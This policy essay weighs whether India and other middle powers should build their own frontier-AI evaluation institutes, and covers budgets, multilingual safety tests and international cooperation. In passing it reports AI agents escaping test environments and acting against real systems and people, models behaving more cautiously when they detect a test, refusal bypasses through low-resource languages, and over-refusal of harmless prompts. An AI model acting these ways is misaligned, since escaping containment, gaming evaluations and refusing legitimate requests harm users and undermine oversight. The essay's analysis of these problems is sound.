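# Should middle powers like India build their own frontier-model evaluation capacity?

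## What a national AI evaluation institute does, and what India has set up

A national AI evaluation institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models and advises the state on the results. It works mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The best-known institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). In November 2024 several governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed, to link such bodies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

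Most countries have no company that builds frontier models. Their governments must decide whether to build an institute anyway or rely on British, American and European tests. India is a hard case because it is a very large AI market with no frontier developer, and its government has announced an AI Safety Institute that may not yet exist as an organisation.

### Middle powers

Writers on AI policy took the term "middle power" from international relations, where scholars still dispute its meaning. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power by its position in the industry rather than its wealth. Such a country hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model during development. But its market, regional influence or rules give it some leverage over how companies deploy the model and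 what they must demonstrate about it.

The study's cut-off comes from California's Senate Bill 53, which sets the frontier at 10^26 computing operations used in training. A jurisdiction counts as a middle power if no developer headquartered there had reached that threshold by 30 July 2026, according to outside estimates. France and Canada are borderline cases because their developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, train general-purpose models that fall below it. The full sample draws from Asia (India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore), the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates), Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Peru) and Europe (the UK, France, Germany, Switzerland and the EU itself), and also includes Canada and Australia.

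Schwab and colleagues reviewed each provision in these jurisdictions' laws, guidance and strategies, and found much more monitoring than compulsion. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. The researchers excluded defence and national security, so some governments may have powers that the review didn't cover.

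The UK fits awkwardly on this list. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, although an American company owns it. More importantly, the UK institute is one of the bodies the other middle powers would rely on. The UK is therefore more useful as evidence of what evaluation capacity a state without its own frontier company can build than as another state deciding whether to build it.

### Four different jobs

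People who argue about whether India needs an institute often have different work in mind. Some want it to check whether a new model could help someone make bioweapons before the model goes on sale, while others want it to check whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice in Marathi. This rough comparison shows how these needs differ.

| Job | Access | Computing power | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
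| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | The developer's permission, ideally including a version with weakened safeguards | Modest if the model runs on the developer's machines; more for sealed test environments | Specialists in biology, chemistry and hacking; engineers who can draw out a model's full ability; strong security |
| Testing models already on the market | A customer's account, or a download | Modest through an account; a cluster of advanced chips for the largest downloadable models | Evaluation engineers and statisticians |
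| Testing in local languages and settings | Usually a customer's account | Small | Native speakers, and people who know the clinic, court or bank in question |
| Understanding other people's results well enough to act | Full test reports, including confidential parts | Almost none | A small team with experience of running tests, in close contact with regulators |

Testing before release depends on pre-release access, meaning a developer's permission to test a model before customers can use it. Even the UK institute has reportedly had trouble getting this access. In May 2024 a committee of British MPs, whose findings WiredGov carried, raised concern at suggestions that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models. Testing could also cause the kind of incident it is meant to prevent if an institute cannot contain the model. Schwab and colleagues cite accounts from July 2026,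 by the UK institute and two developers, of AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The UK institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

A government can test models already on the market without special access from the developer, though the developer may close an account that keeps probing for forbidden answers. That risk doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so testing them is limited mainly by hardware. India is fairly well placed on hardware. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's Press Information Bureau, reports that the national AI programme had brought more than 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) into a subsidised computing facility by February 2026. The weakness of testing released models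 is that the public already has them when the results come in.

Local testing needs less infrastructure and more knowledge of the country. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing firm AiEnsured, said tests for India would have to account for language, regional accents, gender, caste, religion and socioeconomic differences. Few such tests exist yet. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark" (a standard set of test questions or tasks).

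The last job in the table costs the least and is the easiest to overlook. If the UK institute reports that a new model can carry out most of a network attack unaided, someone in Delhi has to judge whether the defences in the test resemble an Indian bank's, how much the result would change with a different setup, and whom to warn. That takes a few people who have run such tests and a regulator willing to listen to them.

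### India's institute on paper

The Indian government was consulting on an institute by late 2024. That December, the MP Derek O'Brien asked in parliament whether it would advise rather than regulate. The reply from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), described the country's AI programme at length but did not answer his question.

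IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a government notice. The official reasons were largely domestic. In *India Takes the Lead* (2025), IndiaAI, the ministry division that runs the programme, promised research on AI risks that would use Indian datasets and suit the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. In May 2025 IndiaAI added the aims of protecting Indian citizens from harm and finding approaches to safety "relevant to the developing world". Only one line of the May mandate, on preparing India for next-generation AI systems, points towards frontier models.

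The IndiaAI Safety Institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small centre sets the agenda and hands projects to universities, research bodies, companies and start-ups. Each partner is to open an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the centre assigns work according to each cell's strengths. This suits a country whose AI researchers are spread over many campuses, and it saves the state from hiring them. The design fits research on bias or deepfakes better than pre-release testing, where a developer would have to trust every cell that handled its unreleased model. IndiaAI extended the deadline for partner applications once, to 9 July 2025.

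The institute is part of the "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, includes the ministry's account of the mission's budget in crore (units of ten million rupees).

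| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Five-year budget (₹ crore) |
| --- | --- |
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation centre (Indian-built models) | 1,971.37 |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 |
| Skills | 882.94 |
| Application development | 689.05 |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 |
| Total | 10,371.92 |

The safety pillar gets about 0.2% of the mission's budget, a fifth of what the mission sets aside for overheads. This is roughly $2 million over five years, and it has to fund everything under the pillar, including the institute. The mission is ten months older than the institute, so the ministry may have added money since, but the figures parliament received in March 2026 include no such addition.

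So far the pillar has mostly paid for research projects. MeitY's list of the first eight includes one at IIT Jodhpur on machine unlearning (making a trained model forget something), one at the National Institute of Technology Raipur on bias in health-care systems, and a toolkit from Civic Data Labs for auditing algorithms. It also includes Track-LLM, a project at Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham university on risk assessment for large language models. None of the eight titles mentions biological, chemical or cyber misuse. In a second round, IndiaAI chose five of more than 400 proposals, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*.

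The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, by Balaraman Ravindran, Abhishek Singh, Debjani Ghosh and colleagues, give the fullest account of the institute's role. The ministry released them on 5 November 2025. Ravindran's committee wanted India to govern the uses of AI through existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank for finance, and not to regulate the underlying technology. It proposed an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators to coordinate policy, with an expert committee to brief it. The institute would give both bodies risk assessments, draft standards and testing methods, train officials and represent India in the International Network.

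Regulators would keep enforcement, and the institute would be an adviser, as Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* had also proposed in 2024. This answers O'Brien's question, though only as a recommendation. The committee wrote that the institute should "test and evaluate AI systems for risks", but its list of functions mentions neither frontier models nor pre-release access. Of the four jobs, these functions come closest to local testing and interpreting other people's results.

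### Whether the institute exists

On 23 September 2026, Business Standard reported that the government had established the institute. Eight days later, the headline of a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), implied that it had not.

Official documents are inconsistent about whether the IndiaAI Safety Institute already exists. In January 2025 IndiaAI wrote that the institute "will be set up". By May, a notice inviting partners to do the institute's work stated that it "has been established". In November Ravindran's committee described it as "recently established" and recommended giving it a dedicated secretariat and adequate resources, which suggests that it lacked them. In February 2026 PIB listed the institute among new bodies whose establishment the Guidelines recommend. Two days later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called it a "dedicated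 mechanism" for ethical and safe AI, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026).

In the latest remark on the institute, on 7 October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, told a conference in Delhi that the safety pillar had 13 projects and that the mission meant to add more following the institute's "formal constitution". The phrase is Business Standard's paraphrase, but it most naturally means that this step had not yet happened.

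The two newspapers were probably using one name for different things. India has a programme with a mandate, a place in a budget and 13 research projects at outside institutions. It does not yet seem to have a formally constituted organisation with its own permanent staff, which people usually picture when they compare it with the UK institute. The government appears not to have published a staff count, a separate budget for the institute, a list of the partners it chose after the 2025 call, or any evaluation of a frontier model in the institute's name.

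### The law that has not arrived

A statute could give the institute a legal basis and the power to demand access. When the Guidelines came out, the official position was that India did not yet need a separate AI law. Ravindran's committee also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless these proved necessary.

That position has since shifted. In March 2026 the parliamentary committee recommended comprehensive AI legislation, according to Vision IAS's *Standing Committee Report on Impact of the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary for civil-service candidates. On 3 July the ministry's top official, IT Secretary S. Krishnan, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported. He would not give a date.

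Even so, the ministry's interest in frontier models remained limited. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, ministry sources said that India was "not at the frontier end of it" and had no reason to pause its own work. They pointed to an existing duty to report cyber incidents, which they were tightening (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026).

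On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for future regulation. The minister wanted it to focus on safety, with subjects including deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Vaishnaw also said that industry must take "the primary responsibility" for the risks. This differs considerably from what Padmanabhuni had asked for two weeks earlier, a regulator able to demand tests and delay a release.

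The consultation paper was due within a month, by early November, but was still unpublished on 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Until a law requires developers to provide access, an Indian institute that wants to test a model before release will have to ask the developer.

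## The case for testing at home

A government that cannot test an AI model has to rely on someone else's judgment of how safe it is, usually that of the developer or the developer's home government. Indian writers who want a national institute mostly start from this dependence. There is also a legal argument, which is that some countries now require safety reports that officials must be able to judge. A practical argument is that most safety testing is done in English.

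### Sovereignty

The early Indian essays were as much about diplomacy as about testing. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued that an institute would give the government expertise and keep India in the international talks on AI safety. They expected companies to support it because national testing capacity could help prevent burdensome regulation.

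Other people in industry and government were less sure. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024), then Carnegie India's director, reported that sceptics feared "yet another bureaucracy for regulation" and wondered whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri proposed a distinctly Indian body, based at a leading technology university or an incubator and kept away from regulators, where engineers from Kenya or Germany could come to adapt open models for farming, water or health. That might win India influence among developing countries, but little of it is testing. An October 2024 proposal in Tech Policy Press by Jameela Sahiba, of the Delhi think tank The Dialogue, came closer to testing. Sahiba wanted a safety framework for AI applications in sectors such as health care and finance.

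By 2026 the argument had become more about power. "Sovereignty in AI need not mean building the models," wrote Aneja (2026) in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*. It can mean choosing between other people's models on India's own terms, but a state can only set terms it can check. Aneja proposes using procurement to set them. The Indian state is among the country's largest buyers of AI, so it could refuse to buy a system without independent evidence that it works in Indian languages and is safe where officials will use it. This needs neither a new law nor a developer's permission. It would not cover chatbots that Indians use privately, though, and Aneja concedes that evaluation is immature. In a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models.

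Ravindran and Joshi (2026) based their argument in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* on the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to get a full picture of what its agents had done. Ravindran and Joshi still thought the guidelines from Ravindran's committee were sound, but wrote that India lacked an "operational layer of experts" whose daily job is to measure, monitor and inspect.

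The incident is good evidence against relying on a developer's word, because for weeks the developer didn't know the facts either. It is weaker evidence for an Indian institute, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own machines, and testers in Delhi with an ordinary customer's account would have seen none of it.

Some Indian executives would therefore start with deployed AI systems. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He would keep rules for models voluntary but set binding rules for systems that decide on hiring, credit, insurance or public services. He would reconsider if an Indian lab trained a model at frontier scale, or if a deployed system caused systemic harm in India. On this view, the institute should first test finished products, such as a bank's loan-screening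 tool, in the conditions where people use them.

Testing only the AI that Indian organisations deploy is a sensible first priority, but it misses risks such as a criminal abroad using a frontier model to attack an Indian payment system that contains no AI. In Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), the columnist Lalitagauri Kulkarni argued for national capacity on these grounds. The Reserve Bank of India had just named AI as a new form of operational risk, and Kulkarni wanted Indian institutions to be able to judge when a frontier model is safe enough for the country's conditions.

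Sovereignty is a better argument for having access to independent testing than for doing all of it nationally. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes as strong a case for independence as any of the Indian essays, arguing that a country that depends on foreign models may stay formally sovereign while losing practical control over its infrastructure. But it includes testing among the things that middle powers should pool, because testing benefits from scale, and it argues that national control matters more for decisions about applications, deployment and language.

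### Laws that need someone to check them

South Korea has a more concrete reason for keeping testers. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) lists the three areas it covers: "high-impact" uses of AI, transparency for generative AI, and safety duties for "high-performance" AI. The safety duties concern frontier models.

South Korea's threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total during a model's training. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators of systems above this threshold may have to run a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the government on both. Exceeding the threshold may not be enough to trigger these duties, because a draft of the detailed rules added risk-based criteria, according to the law firm Baker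 Botts. The firm also notes that the Act can apply to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market.

This threshold also defines a middle power in Schwab and colleagues' study, so no South Korean company meets it yet and the duties fall on foreign developers. The duties seem to have some effect, since the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check that they comply before launching in Korea.

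The Act also provides for a national AI safety institute, which Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists in a chapter on promoting AI and building trust in it. That placement suggests the institute will advise more than inspect. Since only the EU legally requires model evaluations, the Korean institute probably can't force a company to have its model tested. When officials check whether companies are meeting their duties, the institute will most likely help them judge what the companies send in. Risk management plans for frontier models are technical, and an official who has never run an evaluation will struggle to tell whether a well-written plan is also thorough.

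India currently has no such duty to enforce, so this argument depends on whether the promised law requires safety reports. If it does, the government will need people who can read them, and finding and training those people after the law passes would take time.

Canada and Japan had less specific reasons. Mohanty and Bharadwaj count both as part of the "Bletchley effect", their term for the run of new institutes that followed the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both institutes made modest but useful contributions to the International Network's multilingual test, and neither contribution required an unreleased model. The Canadian institute analysed Cantonese, one of the ten languages most spoken in Canadian homes. Japan repeated the Japanese tests on its own systems, and some of the prompts came from a dataset by its National Institute of Informatics.

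### The ten-language test

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes that test in detail. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran the same evaluation and compared results. They covered English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, a language of southern India. India did not take part, so another country's institute had to supply the Telugu speaker.

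The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 about private information, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and breaches of intellectual property. Translating the set, in some cases only partly, into the other nine languages added more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers as acceptable or not. Human speakers then reviewed them, and their verdict counted where it differed from the model's.

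On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though the institutes did not disclose which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English scores. They did worst on attempts to trick them, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

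The disagreement rate between the automated grader and the humans is more useful to anyone planning Indian tests. They graded 18.9% of answers differently in Japanese, the highest rate, and 15.0% in Telugu, the second highest. The rate was about 11% in Mandarin, between 7% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and no more than 5% in the other four languages.

Disagreements with the automated grader arose most often when a model opened with a warning but gave the harmful help anyway, and the grader passed the response because of the warning. One prompt asked how to launch a deepfake advertising campaign using a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both models refused when asked in English. When asked in Telugu, both answered, though in English, and one gave step-by-step instructions with a short section on ethics at the end. The automated grader passed that response because of the ethics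 section.

Other Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they made no sense. One model replied in English to more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts. The test itself caused part of the problem, since some prompts had been translated from Japanese to English to Telugu and still asked about people in Yokohama. The Canadian team had a related problem with Cantonese. It judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and in that setting some prompts meant to show malicious use no longer did.

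These results are more useful as a pilot of a method than as a measurement of today's models. The figures come from a single run per language, and one person graded all the Telugu. The models are also old, since they predate February 2025, when Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its account of the exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*. The Korea AI Safety Institute drew mainly methodological lessons from the exercise, namely that grading is subjective, translation is imperfect and automated grading has limits.

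### Safety failures in Indian languages

Later work covers more Indian languages. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them into twelve South Asian languages. Ten models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in every language.

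That sounds worse than it is, because agreement across twelve languages is a very strict standard. If a model gave its usual label 85% of the time in each language, independently, all twelve labels would match for only about 14% of prompts (0.85^12). Some of the inconsistency also comes from the grader, whose agreement with human annotators was decent but far from perfect.

On a separate measure of consistency across languages, xAI's Grok-3 scored 85% and the much smaller Mistral-7B scored 58%. Under 1% of Grok-3's answers were unsafe, compared with 46% of Mistral-7B's. Mistral-7B also refused 62% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, so a model can be both unsafe and overcautious. Grok-3's better results suggest that language gaps may shrink as models improve, which would weaken this part of the case for an institute, but it isn't safe to assume that the gaps have closed.

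*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) points to a subtler problem. The researchers sent harmful prompts to several open-weight models in English and Indian languages, and varied the cues about whether the model was in real use or under test. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each of three models refused.

| Model and setting | English | Hindi | Tamil | Kannada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
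| Gemma 3 27B, in use | 71.9 | 79.9 | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, told it is a test | 87.9 | 91.5 | 87.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, in use | 80.9 | 76.4 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, told it is a test | 91.5 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, in use | 75.9 | 78.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, told it is a test | 84.4 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 88.4 |

Gemma was much more cautious in Kannada than in English, while the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were less cautious. An English score therefore doesn't show whether a model will be more or less cautious in Kannada. When Qwen3 had a clear sign that it was being tested, its 17-point gap between English and Kannada shrank to less than 3 points, so a test that carelessly gives such signs could miss the gap.

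In July 2026, India's IT ministry published *Inspect India Evals*, a set of six tests built on Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. One covers India's public digital services, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payment network. It checks that a model refuses to help forge an Aadhaar document but still explains how to enrol, since refusing both would shut people out of services they are entitled to. The ministry says no existing test did this. When Mayank Vatsa complained three months later that there was no Indian safety benchmark, India already had at least the beginnings of one.

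The first results are too limited to use. The ministry ran five small open-weight models on five questions per test (five per language on the general-knowledge test). All five models refused every harmful request in the language-safety test, but a model that refused only 55% of such requests would still refuse all five about one time in twenty. The differences between models passed the ministry's check for statistical significance only on the public digital services test, where scores ranged from 20% to 100%. The automated grader was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models being tested. It scored 26% on the multilingual general-knowledge test, about what guessing would get on four-option questions.

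### How much work a proper test takes

Suppose a tester gives a model 500 harmful prompts in English and the same 500 in Hindi, and the model refuses 90% in English and 85% in Hindi. The gap is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.* The tester can be fairly confident that the model refuses less often in Hindi, but the true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 9 points. With 200 prompts in each language, the margin would be over 6 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

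India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled" languages. Testing a model with 500 prompts in each language takes 11,000 prompts, and a competent speaker has to grade every answer. At three minutes per answer, that is 550 hours of work per model, or 25 hours per language. That much grading is manageable, but it is hard to find people in all 22 languages who can also tell whether instructions for a payment fraud would work, and to bring them back for every important new model. An automated grader can't simply replace them. If it misjudges 15% of answers, as in Telugu, its errors could easily hide a real 5-point gap or create a false one.

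For this kind of testing, skilled people are likely to be scarcer than chips. The ministry ran its pilot on a single advanced chip, a tiny fraction of what India's subsidised facility holds.

*\*The margin is 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.85 × 0.15/500), or about 4.1 points. It treats the two sets of answers as independent. Because the prompts are translations of each other, the real margin would probably be a little smaller.*

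### Whether this needs an institute

The main objection to the language argument is that none of this work requires a frontier institute. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri work at the software company Oracle and used public access to test their ten models. The International Network chose models that anyone can download. An Indian university could do the same with a modest grant and would have students who speak the languages.

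The objection is largely right. Language testing, such as checking how a chatbot answers in Odia, doesn't require secret access, and building a secure laboratory for unreleased models to do it would be a mistake. But universities lack continuity and authority. A researcher can publish a good test once, but has little reason to rerun it on every new model for years, and cannot stop a ministry from buying a system that fails. A small public body could pay for the graders, keep some prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, and tie the results to procurement, as Aneja suggests. India's hub-and-spoke plan suits that job well.

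The overlap with frontier testing is narrower. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but helps when asked in Telugu, attackers anywhere can ask in Telugu, using translation software if necessary. Testers who find this flaw after release can only report it. Telugu speakers need to take part in testing before release, while the developer can still fix the model. For that, India needs either the developer's permission or a partner that already has it.

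## The case for sharing the work, and what an institute costs

The UK institute is the partner most likely to have that permission, and copying it would cost far more than India has set aside. The UK's AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, and it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. In October 2026, the British government announced a further £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). India has budgeted roughly $2 million over five years for its entire safety pillar, enough to fund the UK institute for little more than a week.

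The table compares the Canadian and Japanese institutes with the two bodies they might otherwise rely on. The Canadian figures come from the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) and Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. Most of the Japanese and American figures come from *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the Japanese institute.

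| Body | Host | Funding | In US dollars (approximate) | Staff and computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | $89m a year, plus $161m | Over 200 staff in September 2025, about 90 of them specialists; priority access to public supercomputers |
| US centre | National Institute of Standards and Technology | $10m in 2024 | $10m | About 30 staff in 2024, with a target of 80 |
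| Canadian institute | Federal innovation department | C$50m over five years from 2024; C$50m for expansion in the 2026 AI strategy | $7m a year, then $36m | Funds outside researchers through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |
| Japanese institute | Innovation Platform Agency, a state IT body | ¥380m in the 2024 supplementary budget; ¥8.8bn in the 2025 one | $2.5m, then $59m | 31 staff, some shared with other agencies; dedicated test equipment planned |

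### What a small budget buys

Japan's institute is the best guide to what an institute can do on a few million dollars. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office concluded that it had neither the researchers nor the equipment to build its own testing tools or run its own evaluations. NEC and other contractors had built an automated testing tool that the institute published. The institute had not examined any model for hidden backdoors. The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute had produced only safety guides for companies because it was short of people and money.

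That verdict is probably a little harsh, since the Cabinet Office was arguing for a bigger institute. The guides are useful to a company that has never tested a chatbot, and Japan has helped lead joint tests abroad.

Japan's next problem is finding staff. The 2025 supplementary budget gave the institute more than twenty times as much as the 2024 one, but under the plan its staff only doubles to 60 in the first year and reaches 100 by the third. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants 200, to match Britain. To fill the gap quickly, the government asked ministries to lend 13 officials for a year or two. Only three would work on AI security, while five would write guidelines for fields such as health care and robotics, and three would run the office.

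Pay is part of the difficulty. In December 2025, a committee of Japan's governing party asked for the institute to be free to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. Britain already pays an allowance to attract engineers from technology companies and universities. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, urges Canada to copy it. The commentary argues that a government doesn't have to match the best private salaries, only narrow the "chasm" enough for the appeal of public service to make up the rest. That may work for a few dozen people, though an Indian engineer who can do this work could also move to London or San Francisco.

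Dangerous tests also need expensive containment. The UK institute learned this in July 2026, when a model under test acted against real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident. If the best-funded institute had this problem, a new one with a tenth of the money shouldn't begin with such tests.

Language testing is far cheaper. If an Indian institute paid its graders ₹1,000 an hour, the 550 hours needed to check one model in all 22 scheduled languages would cost ₹550,000, or about $6,000. Testing twenty models a year for five years would cost ₹5.5 crore, just over a quarter of the safety pillar's present budget. The institute would also have to pay for translators and a few permanent engineers, but India could afford this programme with a modest increase in funding.

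### Three cheaper designs

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts governments into three groups: those that build testing capacity in-house (Britain and the US), those that rely on law (the EU), and those that rely on open-source tools and research communities (Singapore, Canada and South Korea). Singapore has developed the last approach furthest.

Singapore started with software. In 2022 the government released AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to check their own systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. Project Moonshot, which is for large language models, followed in 2024. A company connects its model, chooses benchmarks or sets of attack prompts, and gets a report on how the model did. The national institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, in a research centre that the government opened in 2022 with S$50 million (about $36 million at the time).

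This has given Singapore, a small country, considerable influence. Its institute ran the ten-language test and helped lead a later one on AI agents. The country also planned a second international meeting of AI safety scientists for 2026 (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The weakness of self-testing tools is that a company chooses what to run and publish. India is already partway along this path, since its IT ministry built its six tests on free British software.

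In January 2025 the French government announced INESIA, which coordinates existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. INESIA has taken part in joint tests and contributed to an international series on good evaluation practice. This arrangement gives the state experienced specialists without a recruitment drive, but they also have other jobs to do. India could try something similar with CERT-In, its cyber emergency team, and STQC, the IT ministry's testing and certification arm. Both would bring more practical security experience than most university cells.

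Australia took longest to decide, debating AI rules for years before it announced an institute in November 2025. The National AI Plan that followed included A$29.9 million (about $20 million) for it. Months before the announcement, Australia had contributed to a joint test of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the test, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. By July 2026 the new institute was contributing to international guidance, according to the department's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

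### What the International Network shares

Most of this cooperation runs through the International Network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India is not a member, according to a July 2026 presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Ravindran's committee wanted an Indian institute to represent the country there. Australia's history suggests that India could join before such an institute is finished, because other government offices can take part.

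After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The United States has been more openly national in its approach. In February 2026 NIST (2026), the agency that houses the US centre, wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, including those at India's AI summit that month. A country relying on the Network should expect the United States, its largest member, to promote its own interests there.

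The Network mainly produces methods. Its joint tests show where institutes get different answers from the same model, and why. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026), and that month the Network issued *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), its guidance on tests that a computer can score. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), Canada's contribution to a related series, asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and use their results. India can read all of this without joining, but only members have a say in which models, languages and dangers they test next.

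Membership might not bring early warnings either. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that Britain and America share information by default if it contains no company secrets and a leak could not help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one. Such information includes evaluation standards, software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute.

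Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods, risk forecasts and most test results with the Network, even after a model's release. Thurnherr argues that Britain and America should by default withhold pre-release results, access to unreleased models and reports of break-ins at AI companies, because developers who fear leaks could stop cooperating, at least while no law compels them. The two countries might still share these privately with trusted allies.

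Thurnherr's paper is a proposal, not a description of the Network's actual rules, and it takes the point of view of the two countries with the most to share. Still, a middle power would find its reasoning hard to dismiss. Suppose British testers find that an unreleased model can break into a common type of banking software. Indian banks would benefit most from hearing this before the model goes on sale, but that is when the UK institute has the most reason to keep quiet. In that case, a private agreement with Britain would help India more than a seat in the Network.

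Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture", in which every institute repeats the same mistake. This is a good reason for a few countries, but not all, to duplicate important tests.

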